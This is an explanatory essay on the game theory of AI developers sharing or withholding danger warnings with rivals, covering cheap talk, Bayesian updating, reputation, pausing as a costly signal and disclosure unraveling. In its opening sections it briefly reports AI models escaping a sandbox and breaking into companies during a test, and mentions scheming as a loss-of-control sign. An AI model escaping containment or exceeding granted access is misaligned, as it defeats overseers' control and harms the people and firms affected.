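# Selective disclosure of warning evidence between rival AI developers

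## What a private warning is and why a rival might doubt it

Selective disclosure of warning evidence occurs when an AI developer finds signs of danger in its own systems and chooses which of them to show a competitor. The competitor sees only what the developer shows and has to decide how much of it to believe. The competitor might doubt the evidence because the developer may gain by exaggerating the danger.

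Warning evidence means any test result, incident or other finding that raises the probability that an AI system is dangerous. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a distinction from intelligence agencies. An indicator is a behavior that would in theory signal a loss of control, such as scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend. An indication is documented evidence that the behavior has occurred. Warning evidence consists of indications, and some researchers want developers to decide in advance how they will respond to it. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), for example, recommends that laboratories start measuring for early signs that AI is speeding up AI research, and pause if they see them unless protective measures are already in place.

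A private warning is warning evidence that one developer has and its rivals do not. Most warnings probably start out private, because developers test their models in-house before anyone else can use them. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes a field that went from very open to much more secretive within several years, so that people with only public information are likely to have a limited or flawed picture of it.

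Suppose two companies, A and B, are training models of about equal strength by similar methods. In a test, A's model gets round a security control and reaches the internet without permission. OpenAI slowed its training twice in 2026 over events of this kind, first in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026), and again in September. A's engineers do not yet know whether the fault lies in this one model or in the training method. If it lies in the method, B's model probably has it too, and everyone would be safer if both companies stopped to find out. But if only A stops, it will fall weeks behind B.

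Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, draws the same contrast in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argues that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. A company that slows down alone risks losing that advantage. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged the competitive disadvantages of slowing development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission. This is a chief executive's account of his own company, and the blogger thezvi accepts only some of it in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite a near-term disadvantage and at other times does not.

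Each developer can race, which means developing at full speed, or pace, which means developing no faster than safety work can keep up. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which is about states rather than companies, calls such a situation a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer that both hold back but will race if it expects the other to race. On that view, a side that learns how dangerous the race is, and knows that the other side has learned it too, has more reason to expect restraint.

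So A has a good reason to tell B what it found. In game theory, A is the sender, which holds the evidence and chooses what to reveal, and B is the receiver, which reads what A reveals and then acts. In 2023, experts were lukewarm about even milder contact between rivals. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, a survey of expert opinion from that year, asked whether laboratories should notify one another before deploying powerful models. That item drew the lowest agreement of all, with a mean of 0.4, where 0.9 counted as "somewhat agreed". The survey also found some evidence that laboratories already notified one another.

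### Two opposite temptations

B might doubt the warning because A would want B to slow down even if the test had found nothing. A developer that wants its rival to slow down gains by exaggerating the danger. It gains most when it is behind, or when it can keep working while the rival stops. Raising alarm may also help it sell products, or bring on rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

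Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made an accusation of this kind in April 2026, after Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from the public, saying it was too good at finding security flaws. HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*, which relays an account by Business Insider, reports that he called the warning fear-based marketing and compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and then offers to sell you a shelter. In the same interview he acknowledged that some of the safety concerns would be legitimate. This makes the doubt harder to answer, because a receiver can accept that a warning may be true and still think the sender would have issued it anyway.

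The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that by September Altman said he agreed with Amodei on the need to pace frontier AI development. By then OpenAI had experienced a serious incident of its own and no longer had to take Anthropic's word for the danger. But too much else changed between April and September for this one reversal to prove that the incident changed Altman's position.

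Other readers stayed suspicious. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had filed a draft prospectus and that xAI, whose head backed Amodei, had raised $20 billion. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto lists several readings of Amodei's essay, including that it was a marketing ploy ahead of a stock market debut. He also quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which took the essay for an attempt to curb China's AI development. These readers based their conclusions on what the sender stood to gain and did not need to examine any evidence about AI systems.

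A developer may also face the opposite temptation, to hide a danger, because publishing an alarming result might prompt an investigation, lose a contract or depress its share price. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google disclosed in September 2026, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May during a cybersecurity test. The four-month delay is consistent with this temptation but does not by itself show that Google meant to conceal anything.

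A company may also have more innocent reasons for silence. A full account of a failed test may reveal how it trains its models, and thezvi observes that even a well-meaning laboratory with nothing else to hide has intellectual property to protect.

A company can be tempted to exaggerate a warning to one audience and play it down to another. A might want B to think the danger is serious and the regulator to think it is minor, or not to hear about it at all. A public statement reaches both audiences, which makes it somewhat harder to tell them different things, but a private message to B does not. The receiver therefore cannot apply the same correction to every warning, such as always discounting it. It has to consider whether this sender would want to exaggerate or understate the danger to this audience.

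### Asserting, withholding and selecting

How much a sender can slant its evidence depends on what the receiver can check. Suppose developer A has run twenty tests on its model, and three of them produced warning signs.

A can tell B that the model is dangerous without attaching any evidence. This is cheap talk, a message that the sender gives up nothing to send and the receiver cannot check. A could send the same message if no test had found a danger. The heads of the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on one Saturday in September 2026, as Berkowitz described in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Taken alone, those endorsements were also cheap talk, however sincere. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) asks how hard a signal would be to send without doing what it stands for, and holds that declarations of good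 intent carry no information unless they reliably accompany good conduct. Unsupported warnings can also make later ones harder to believe. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) recalls that some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 demanded extreme actions without evidence to justify them, and says that a backlash was inevitable.

Verifiable evidence is evidence that the sender can hide but cannot forge. If A can give B evidence of this kind, such as complete logs of a test that B can run again to authenticate them, A can no longer invent an alarm. It can still withhold, which means disclosing less than it could. For example, it might send B nothing, or report that tests took place but keep the results to itself.

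A can also send B the three alarms and leave out the seventeen quiet tests. Choosing which results to show from a larger pool is called selection, or cherry-picking. A developer with the opposite motive would send a regulator the quiet tests and leave out the alarms. Selection is also a form of withholding, but a receiver that gets nothing at all knows it and can draw conclusions from the silence. If B gets three authentic alarms, it may not know whether they came from three tests or three hundred, so it may be badly misled even though everything A sent is true.

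### How far one alarm should move a rival

To see what such doubts cost, it helps to know first how far an honest warning should move B. The rule for this is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds of danger are the probability that a system is dangerous divided by the probability that it is safe, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then:

odds of danger after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds of danger before it

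The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the system is dangerous than if it is safe:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | dangerous) ÷ P(evidence | safe)

Suppose B initially thinks models of this sort have a 10% probability of being dangerous. A has a test that raises an alarm for 50% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 50 ÷ 10 = 5. If A runs the test once and honestly reports an alarm, B multiplies its prior odds of 1 to 9 by 5 and gets 5 to 9, a probability of 5/14, or about 36%.

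The same calculation can be done in whole numbers. If 100 out of 1,000 systems are dangerous, the test raises an alarm for 50 of them and for 90 of the 900 safe ones, and 50 out of 140 is again about 36%. Most alarms are false even though nobody has lied, so B cannot conclude that A was bluffing merely because a system that set off the alarm later proves safe. An honestly reported test with no alarm would have lowered B's estimate of the danger to 50 out of 860, or about 6%.

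Whether 36% is enough depends on B's action threshold, the probability of danger above which a developer will pause or take on a safety project. One simple way to estimate the threshold is to compare what B loses by pausing with the loss a pause would prevent. If B loses 30 units of whatever it values by pausing, and a pause prevents a loss of 100 units when the system is dangerous, then pausing is worthwhile once the probability of danger passes 30%. A's one honest alarm is then enough, since 36% is above that threshold.

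These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real test. The threshold is just below 36% so that small changes make a visible difference. There is no industry-standard threshold to use instead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists agreed risk thresholds, along with shared incident reporting, among the directions safety research still has to pursue.

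The threshold rises if B expects A to carry on regardless, because pausing would then lose B its position in the race as well as time. If the loss from pausing grows from 30 to 40, the threshold rises to 40%, and B does nothing even though it fully believes A's warning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that in a future race officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

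Whether or not A is honest, B may also doubt that A's finding applies to B's own model. Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if OpenAI's worst incident of the year had happened to it, but a company that trains its models differently might reasonably disagree. If B thinks there is an even chance that A's alarm has no bearing on B's system, its estimate falls halfway between 36% and 10%, at 23%, which is too low to act on.

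Skepticism is the further discount that a receiver applies because the sender chose what to show. B estimates how likely A would be to send this message if the system were safe, rather than how likely the test would be to give a warning. If this lowers the likelihood ratio from 5 to 3, the odds become 3 to 9, the probability becomes 25%, and B keeps racing. Any ratio below about 3.9 has the same effect, so fairly mild skepticism is enough to make B disregard a true warning. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* combines this skepticism with the raised threshold in a game between two laboratories.

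### When the sender's choice and the receiver's reading fit

How much B should discount A's warning depends on what A does, which in turn depends on the discount A expects. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither the sender nor the receiver could do better by changing its own strategy while the other's stayed the same. If B paused at every claim of danger, and A gained from each pause, A would claim danger whatever its test had found. The claim would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, so B's estimate would stay at 10%, and trusting the claim would no longer be B's best strategy.

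Rosenstock starts with a game in which the players' interests align. One player sees how a coin lands, and both earn a reward if the other learns the result. With some feedback, the two eventually settle on a shared language, even if they began without one. A and B have some of that common interest because neither wants a catastrophe, but they also want to beat each other. How much B learns from A depends on the relative strength of those motives and on what B can verify.

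Game theory can show which warnings remain credible under stated assumptions about motives, knowledge and proof, but not whether real companies meet those assumptions. Laboratory experiments assign people the roles of sender and receiver and pay them according to the outcome. They can show whether receivers are as suspicious of silence and hand-picked results as the theory requires, but the players are not AI companies and the sums are small. The developers' own record involves real stakes, but it is short, does not come from an experiment, and consists largely of what the developers chose to disclose.

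## Theory: warnings that cannot be checked

A warning that B cannot check may still be useful to B if A does not want B to overreact too much. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the classic model of cheap talk, shows how much such a warning can convey.

In this application of the model, A and B are AI developers, and the danger is a number θ between 0 (harmless) and 1 (the worst case). A knows θ, while B initially thinks every value is equally likely. B then chooses a level of caution, a, on the same scale, which could be the share of its staff and computing power that goes to safety work. B wants its caution to match the danger, so its loss is (a − θ)². A wants B to be more cautious than that by a fixed amount b, so A's loss is (a − θ − b)². Both companies know b, which economists call the sender's bias.

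### Why only coarse warnings survive

If B believed exact figures, A would report θ + b instead of θ. If B learned to subtract b, A would add 2b, and so on. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, point out that this escalation rules out only precise messages. If B responds to A's words in just a few ways, every available exaggeration may be bigger than A wants.

Suppose A can call the danger either "minor" or "serious", and switches from one word to the other at a cutoff t. On hearing "minor", B knows only that θ lies between 0 and t, so it picks the middle, t/2. On hearing "serious", it picks (1 + t)/2. At the cutoff A must be indifferent between the two words, or it would switch somewhere else. A's ideal level of caution there is t + b, which must therefore lie halfway between B's two responses:

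t + b = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2], which gives t = ½ − 2b

When b = 0.05, the cutoff between a "minor" and a "serious" warning is a danger of 0.4. If the true danger is 0.3, A wants B's caution to be 0.35. B responds to "minor" with caution of 0.2 and to "serious" with 0.7. A therefore tells the truth and says "minor", because 0.2 is closer to 0.35 than 0.7 is.

The same condition holds at every cutoff when there are more than two words. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of a course at MIT, reduces it to a simple rule, which makes each interval 4b wider than the one below it. If the lowest interval has width w, then n intervals fill the scale from 0 to 1 when

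nw + 2n(n − 1)b = 1

Because w must be positive, n messages are possible only if 2n(n − 1)b is less than 1. For b = 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.6 with three messages and 1.2 with four, so A can use at most three. With three messages, the lowest interval has width 0.4/3, or about 0.13, and the cutoffs are near 0.13 and 0.47.

| A's message | Danger it covers | B's caution |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
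| Moderate | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Severe | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

The widest interval covers the most serious risks. B responds with caution of 0.73 whether the danger is 0.5 or 1, which is too much in the first case and far too little in the second. A developer that has found the worst possible danger cannot give a warning that a developer with a middling danger would not also give. Reassurance is more precise, because B has little reason to doubt a company that wants it to be careful and still tells it not to worry. If A wanted to play the danger down, as it might with a regulator, its alarms would be more informative than its reassurances.

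As b grows, A can convey fewer distinct messages. Four are possible only if b is below about 0.042, three if it is below about 0.083, and two if it is below 0.25. At 0.25 or more, A can convey no information, and B acts as it would have if A had said nothing.

These figures depend on the squared losses and on B's initial beliefs being evenly spread, but Crawford and Sobel show that under standard assumptions the sender always reveals only which interval the truth falls in. For any two of B's responses, there is a level of danger at which A is indifferent between them, and both A's ideal response and B's own must lie between the two. Because those ideals are some distance apart, B's responses must be at least that far apart, so only a limited number can fit on the scale. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct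 proof in a corrigendum, so the theorem stands.

Coarse messages are still useful. With b = 0.05, the three messages in the table reduce B's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.016, or by about 81%. A's average loss is about 0.018, but would be only 0.0025 (b squared) if A could commit to reporting θ exactly. Because B allows for the exaggeration it expects, A gains nothing on average from being free to exaggerate, and the vagueness of the messages leaves it worse off.

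The theory does not guarantee that the companies will reach the most informative outcome. If B ignores everything A says, A has no reason to choose its words carefully, and B is then right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one. Farrell and Rabin consider this outcome absurd when the two sides share a language and neither has a reason to lie. They think people start from the literal meaning of a message and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

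### How a shared danger reduces the bias

So far b has been just a number, but it depends on how much the two companies have in common. Suppose that a mismatch between B's caution and the danger costs both of them s(a − θ)², because a catastrophe at B would harm A as well. Suppose also that A gains g for each unit of caution B takes, since caution slows B down. A's favorite level of caution for B then works out at θ + g/(2s), so

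b = g/(2s)

If g is half of s, b is 0.25 and A cannot tell B anything. If the shared harm becomes five times as large while the competitive gain stays the same, b falls to 0.05 and A can send three different messages. Companies can therefore tell each other more when the harm they share is larger, even if they compete just as hard.

This works only if A also loses when B is too cautious. Fear of a catastrophe explains why A would want B to take a real danger seriously, but not why A would mind if B stopped for no reason, and only that second concern keeps A from exaggerating. A might mind an unnecessary stop if it would have to stop too, if a less careful third company would overtake them both, or if the false alarm would use up safety staff whom B needs for a worse problem. B also has to know this about A, because the model assumes that both companies know b.

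### When the sender wants its rival to stop regardless

In the harshest kind of race, A loses nothing if B is too cautious, and wants B to stop whether or not the danger is real. B therefore learns nothing from a bare claim of danger, as the previous section showed. Rewording the claim does not help. If B can only stop or carry on, every message A uses in equilibrium must leave B equally likely to stop, because otherwise A would always send the most effective one. Farrell and Rabin give the example of a job applicant who wants the better-paid post whether or not she can do the work. An employer learns nothing from her claim that she can, because she would make it either way.

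A warning often comes with a promise, such as "we will pause if you do". Promises raise a further difficulty, which Robert Aumann described in 1990. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two hunters each choose between stag and rabbits. If both hunt stag they get 9 each, and if both hunt rabbits they get 7 each. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. Hunting stag together is best for both, but stag is the better choice only for a hunter who is more than 7/8 sure that the other will choose it too.

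Suppose one hunter promises to hunt stag. Farrell and Rabin call the promise self-committing, because a hunter who expects to be believed will want to keep it. But it is not self-signaling, because the hunter would want it believed even if it were false. A hunter who secretly plans to go after rabbits gets 8 instead of 7 if the other believes the promise and hunts stag. Aumann concluded that the other hunter should ignore the promise. A developer's promise to pace has the same weakness if the developer would like its rival to slow down even when the developer itself plans to race.

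Farrell and Rabin find Aumann's argument forceful but doubt its conclusion. They suspect that talking would help a good deal in getting both hunters to hunt the stag. They note that antitrust law discourages competitors from discussing prices, even though "you cut your output and I'll cut mine" has the very flaw Aumann described. They add that people lie less than game theory suggests they should.

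*Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk* (Baliga and Morris, 2002) acknowledges that earlier experiments and evolutionary models favored the more hopeful view, but those concerned games in which everyone knew everyone's payoffs. In the paper's model, the listener does not know the speaker's payoffs, just as B does not know how much A would lose by pausing. Two firms each decide whether to invest in a project that earns them 100 each if both invest and nothing otherwise. Investing costs the second firm 90. It costs the first firm 90 with probability 4/5 and 110 with probability 1/5, and only the first firm knows which. The first firm will never invest if its cost is 110. Even if it always invests when its cost is 90, the second firm's expected return from investing is 4/5 × 10 − 1/5 × 90 = −10. The second firm therefore stays out, and so does the first.

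Whether talk helps depends on x, a small side effect on each firm when the other invests. If x is −1, the first firm can truthfully announce its cost, and both invest when that cost is low. If x is +1, joint investment is slightly more attractive to both firms, but even a high-cost firm wants the other to invest and would claim that its own cost was low. The second firm therefore doesn't believe the announcement, and neither firm invests.

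If investing stands for joining a pause, the existence of developers that would never pause can prevent a willing developer from being believed. Baliga and Morris add in a footnote that only the side effect on the high-cost type (here, the developer that would never pause) matters. B could therefore believe a willing A if developers determined to race gained nothing from B's pausing, but in a contest for the lead they almost certainly would gain from it.

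Baliga and Morris also prove that talk conveys nothing if the listener has only two options and every type of speaker prefers the same one. They found this result hard to extend. With more than two options, some communication may survive, although it is fragile. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2010) likewise finds that adversaries' cheap talk can change how states see each other's intentions when a threatened state has options besides backing down or standing firm. A rival developer also has other options, such as running an extra test, delaying a release or moving staff.

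A may also be able to tell B which of two dangers is worse, even if it cannot credibly say how bad either is. Wolitzky illustrates this with a result by Chakraborty and Harbaugh. A seller has two goods and wants the buyer to take either one. If the seller honestly says which is better, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the seller has no reason to lie because it gains equally from selling either. A likewise has no reason to lie about which of two faults B should look at first if it gains equally when B stops to repair either one. Wolitzky doubts that such outcomes are robust, because even a slight preference for selling one of the goods could determine what the seller says. A would have such a preference between the faults if one took B longer to repair.

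### Talk that can calm an arms race

In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) reach a more hopeful result by letting both sides talk and act. In their model, two countries decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Each would normally prefer that neither did, but the worst outcome for either is to be the only one without them. Each country knows only its own cost of building. A few countries have such low costs that they will build regardless of what the other does, and they can start a chain reaction.

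Suppose that countries' costs of building weapons range evenly from 0 to 1, and that a country loses 1.2 if it is the only one unarmed and gains 0.001 if it is the only one armed. Then the one country in a thousand with a cost below 0.001 will always build. Fear of meeting such a country makes every country with a cost below about 0.0022 build too, which in turn leads those with costs up to about 0.0036 to build. This continues until every country builds, although almost none of them wanted to.

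Now suppose each country can first say "Dove" or "Hawk" for free. Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which this talk is useful, although Aumann's reasoning suggests it would not be, since every country wants the other to stay unarmed and so might be expected to say "Dove". In this equilibrium, countries with fairly low costs of building say "Hawk". They care most about matching what the other side does, and saying "Hawk" lets them know what that will be. If both countries say "Hawk", neither builds, but if only one says it, both build. Countries with high costs say "Dove" because they want peace. Those with the lowest costs also say "Dove", but build anyway.

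When both say "Dove", each knows that its opponent is not fairly tough. This breaks the chain of fear, so peaceful countries can risk staying unarmed. With the illustrative numbers, about 92% of countries are peaceful, and both sides hold back in about 85% of encounters instead of none. As countries that always build become rarer, the chance of an arms race falls toward zero.

Baliga and Sjöström show that if talk sometimes prevents an arms race, peaceful countries must also occasionally face an armed opponent that claimed to be peaceful, because a country determined to build weapons will never admit it.

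The same thing could happen in an AI race only if few developers were determined to race and being the only one to race were worth little. If a developer would rather race even when its rival holds back, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and talk cannot help. Moreover, the countries in this model learn about each other's motives, not about the weapons. Baliga and Sjöström say that cheap talk cannot be the solution if the problem is an imperfect warning system. Friendly words might convince B that A would rather pace, but B still would not know whether A's alarm was genuine.

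### Reputation

If A will have to warn B many times, A may stay honest so that B will believe its later warnings. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone deciding whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. People become credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, but at some point they may benefit from using that credibility to deceive.

An opportunist will therefore tell the truth for as long as its reputation is worth more than what it could gain from a single lie. During that time its record looks just like an honest company's, so the record does not prove good motives. Reputation deters lying least when a warning matters most. If A were an opportunist, it would probably not ruin its reputation with a false alarm to gain a few weeks on an ordinary product, but it might well do so at the point that decided the race, because it would then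 have little further use for being believed.

Stephen Morris showed in *Political Correctness* (2001) that an adviser who wants exactly what the listener wants may still lie if the truth is also what a biased adviser would say. An adviser who cares enough about their reputation conveys no information at all.

This could happen to A with the test from the previous section, which raises an alarm for 50% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. B initially puts the probability of danger at 10%. Suppose B also thinks A is equally likely to be honest or to be an alarmist that reports an alarm whatever the test finds. B would then hear of an alarm 75% of the time if the model is dangerous and 55% of the time if it is safe. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.4, so an alarm raises B's estimate of the danger from 10% to about 13%. It also lowers B's confidence that A is honest from 50% to about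 12%, because alarmists report far more alarms. If A had reported no alarm, B would have been sure that A was honest.

Even if the model later proves dangerous, B's confidence in A recovers only to 33%, still below where it started, because an alarmist was certain to report an alarm and an honest company was not. An honest A that expects to need B's trust later therefore has a reason not to report a genuine alarm. B would have to be about 96% sure from the start that A was honest to reach its 30% action threshold on A's word alone.

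### Pausing as a costly signal

A could also back its warning with an action that would leave it worse off if the warning were false. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2004) models a sender who can combine free messages with messages that are costly to falsify. In that model, as the cost of misreporting shrinks, the outcome approaches that of pure cheap talk. A token penalty for false alarms would therefore change very little.

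The most natural costly signal is for A to pause its own development, because that is what it would do if it believed its own warning. Suppose A knows whether its system is dangerous, and that B will pause if A does. A's pause separates true warnings from false ones if two conditions hold:

- if the system is safe, the pause costs A more than A gains from B's response;
- if the system is dangerous, the pause costs A less than that gain plus the harm it prevents.

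Suppose A loses 30 units by pausing, avoids a loss of 100 if the danger is real, and gains 20 from B's response. If its system is safe, A would lose 10 overall by pausing, so it does not bluff. If the system is dangerous, A gains 90 overall. B can therefore take the pause as proof that the danger is real.

If pausing lowers A's payoff by only 10, A gains 10 by bluffing, so the pause doesn't prove that its warning is true. A may lose little by pausing because it has just finished a training run, is waiting for new chips, or has stopped only work that it could easily postpone. The pause may also be less complete than it looks, for instance if A delays a release but continues training.

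Even an expensive pause is also weak evidence if A might have wanted it for other reasons, such as repairing a commercial fault, satisfying a regulator or looking responsible before selling shares. B therefore has to estimate how often A would pause with a safe system. If A always pauses when its system is dangerous and pauses 20% of the time when it is safe, the likelihood ratio is 5, which raises B's estimate of the probability of danger from 10% to 36%. If A pauses 40% of the time with a safe system, the ratio is 2.5 and B's estimate rises to only about 22%. With a threshold of 30%, B will act only if A would pause less than about 26% of the time with a safe system. To judge OpenAI's slowdowns of 2026 this way, a rival would need to know what each cost the company and what other reasons it had to slow down.

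If pausing alone would lose A the race, A may also carry on despite believing its own warning, and B would be wrong to conclude from this that the warning was false. Rosenstock describes a general dilemma for AI developers, who can send signals that require little change in what they do, but may be unable to stay competitive if they send signals that require large sacrifices.

A's pause may not make B stop, even if it fully convinces B of the danger. Slantchev (2004) studies military mobilization, which a state must pay for whatever happens, but which improves its chance of winning a war. Pausing is also a sacrifice, but it weakens the developer's position. A's pause therefore gives B both better evidence of danger and a better chance of winning if it keeps going. If B mainly fears being left behind, the pause removes that fear and B can stop too, but if B mainly wants to win, the pause may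 give it a reason to speed up.

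## Theory: checkable evidence that is withheld

If developer A benefits whenever its rival B is alarmed, A cannot convince B with a warning alone, but it may be able to show B its test. If the evidence is verifiable, A can only choose whether to show B the result, and under ideal conditions A gains nothing by withholding it.

### How silence unravels

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a model in which the sender's evidence is verifiable and the receiver draws conclusions from whatever the sender leaves out (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024, *From Design to Disclosure*).

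Suppose A tests a training method that both companies use, and the test gives an estimate of the risk between 0 and 1. Before the test, B thinks every value is equally likely. The higher B believes the risk is, the more care it takes. A always wants B to take more care.

Suppose B expects A to reveal only estimates above 0.8. If A is silent, B infers that the estimate lies between 0 and 0.8 and assumes the average, 0.4. But A would rather prove any estimate above 0.4 than have B assume 0.4, so A will reveal those too. Once B realizes this, it takes silence to mean 0.2, and A will reveal everything above 0.2 as well. This process, called unraveling, halves the range that A can hide each round until only an estimate of 0 is left.

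Smith's notes for a Stanford course, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, give a short proof that full disclosure is the only equilibrium. If A withheld a range of estimates, B would respond to silence as if A's estimate were the average of the withheld ones. A would then do better to reveal any estimate above that average.

A skeptical receiver assumes that withheld evidence is whatever would most hurt the sender's case. A wants to raise the alarm, so if it stays silent, a skeptical B assumes the risk is low.

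The argument depends on several assumptions:

- A has evidence, and B knows that it does.
- A can prove what its test found at no cost, and without giving anything else away.
- A always gains when B's estimate of the risk moves in one direction, and B knows which direction that is.
- B can adjust its response to any small change in its estimate.
- B draws the right conclusion from silence, which people in laboratory experiments often fail to do.

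*Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) examines what happens when the receiver has only a few possible responses. Its example is about a seller, but the numbers also fit a rival that can only pause or carry on. Suppose B pauses only if it expects a risk of at least 0.75. A can prove that its estimate is above 0.5 without giving the figure, perhaps with a certificate from an outside tester. Estimates between 0.5 and 1 average 0.75, so B pauses. If A's estimate is 0.9, A gains nothing by being more exact, and if it is 0.6, being more exact would lead B to carry on. B therefore pauses half the time, although the risk reaches 0.75 only a quarter of the time.

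B could prevent this by assuming that the estimate behind any vague certificate is the lowest one consistent with it. A would then have to give the exact estimate whenever it was above 0.75. Both outcomes are equilibria, so the theory does not determine how much B will learn.

Unraveling also requires that A gain something by revealing everything. Ali and colleagues consider a buyer who can prove how much she values a product. If she proves it, the seller will charge her that amount, leaving her no better off than if she had not bought the product. Similarly, if A proves exactly how badly it needs a joint pause, B might demand concessions worth as much to A as the pause. In games of this kind, Ali and colleagues find equilibria with full, partial and no disclosure.

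### When the sender and receiver are competitors

Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura (1990), in *Strategic Information Revelation*, apply the argument to players who may reveal private information before a further game, such as market competition. They show that everyone reveals everything if, broadly, each player can certify what it knows and gains whenever the others' beliefs about it shift in one particular direction. Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez (2014), in *Certifiable Pre‐Play Communication*, study a wider class of games in which several players make public announcements. They look for equilibria in which everyone assumes that a player who fails to disclose is hiding one particular thing.

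A small example shows why certification matters. Two firms choose how much to produce, and the price is 100 minus their combined output. Firm B's cost is 10 per unit. Firm A's is either 10 or 40, and B thinks the two are equally likely. If B learns nothing more, it produces 35 units. If A proves that its cost is 10, B expects tougher competition and cuts its output to 30, which raises A's profit from about 756 to 900. A therefore reveals its cost when it is low, so B can conclude from A's silence that the cost is high.

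Now suppose A can prove that its cost is high by showing its invoices, but cannot prove that its cost is low, because it might have left some invoices out. If its cost is high, A does not want to reveal this weakness. A therefore stays silent whether its cost is high or low, and B learns nothing from the silence. Escudé (2024), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, credits Okuno-Fujiwara and colleagues with introducing this kind of partial verifiability. An AI developer may be in the same position, because it can hand over logs to prove that an alarm occurred but may be unable to prove that there were no others.

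Competition can also change which way A wants B's beliefs to move. Smith suggests that the most important condition may be whether good news for a firm is good or bad news for its competitors. The same applies to bad news. If A's alarm points to a fault in a method that both companies use, B has a reason to slow down. If the fault is in A's model alone, B learns that A is about to lose time, and B may decide to press ahead. A would want to reveal the first kind of fault and hide the second. When A's engineers do not yet know which kind they have found, A cannot be sure how B will react.

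A may withhold its most alarming evidence. Smith describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which a firm wants investors to think well of it, but very good news makes another party more likely to harm it. In some equilibria, the firm discloses only moderate values. Similarly, a developer that wants to alarm its rivals but fears an investigation might report a moderate danger and withhold evidence of an extreme one. Its silence could then mean that its system is either very safe or very dangerous.

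Firms could instead agree to share their findings before they know what those will be. Darrough (1993) points out that disclosure can give away a competitive advantage, but firms are sometimes better off sharing information to coordinate. In her model, as Smith explains it, firms that choose how much to produce will not commit individually to share what they learn about demand, but both would gain from an agreement to share if their products are different enough. The result changes if they compete on price or if the information concerns costs. Jin (2001), in *Strategic Cost Reduction and Cost Revelation*, finds that two price-setting firms conceal their costs even though both would be better off revealing them. Smith warns that such predictions are very sensitive to the assumptions, so we can't use them to determine whether AI developers would share warnings. They do show that rivals may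 fail to share information even when sharing would benefit them all.

### When the rival does not know whether evidence exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect the share price but not the company's future earnings. In his model, investors do not know whether the manager has any information, and a manager who has none cannot prove it. Investors therefore cannot distinguish a manager who is withholding bad news from one who has no news.

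Let q be the probability that A has a test result. As before, the estimated risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and A wants B to think the risk is high. A reveals its estimate if it is above a threshold t and otherwise keeps quiet.

A can be silent for two reasons. With probability 1 − q it has no result, in which case the risk averages ½. With probability qt it has a result below t, and those results average t/2. B's estimate of the risk after silence is therefore

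[(1 − q) × ½ + qt × t/2] ÷ [(1 − q) + qt]

If A's own estimate is exactly t, it must be indifferent between revealing it and keeping quiet, so this expression must equal t. Multiplying out gives

qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0

and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q))/q

| Probability that A has a result (q) | A hides estimates below (t) | Probability that a silent A is hiding something |
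|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

The more certain B is that A ran a test, the smaller the range of results A can hide. When B is certain, t is 0 and A discloses every result. Smith shows that for other distributions, too, the threshold t is always below the average result B initially expected, and rises with the probability that A knows nothing.

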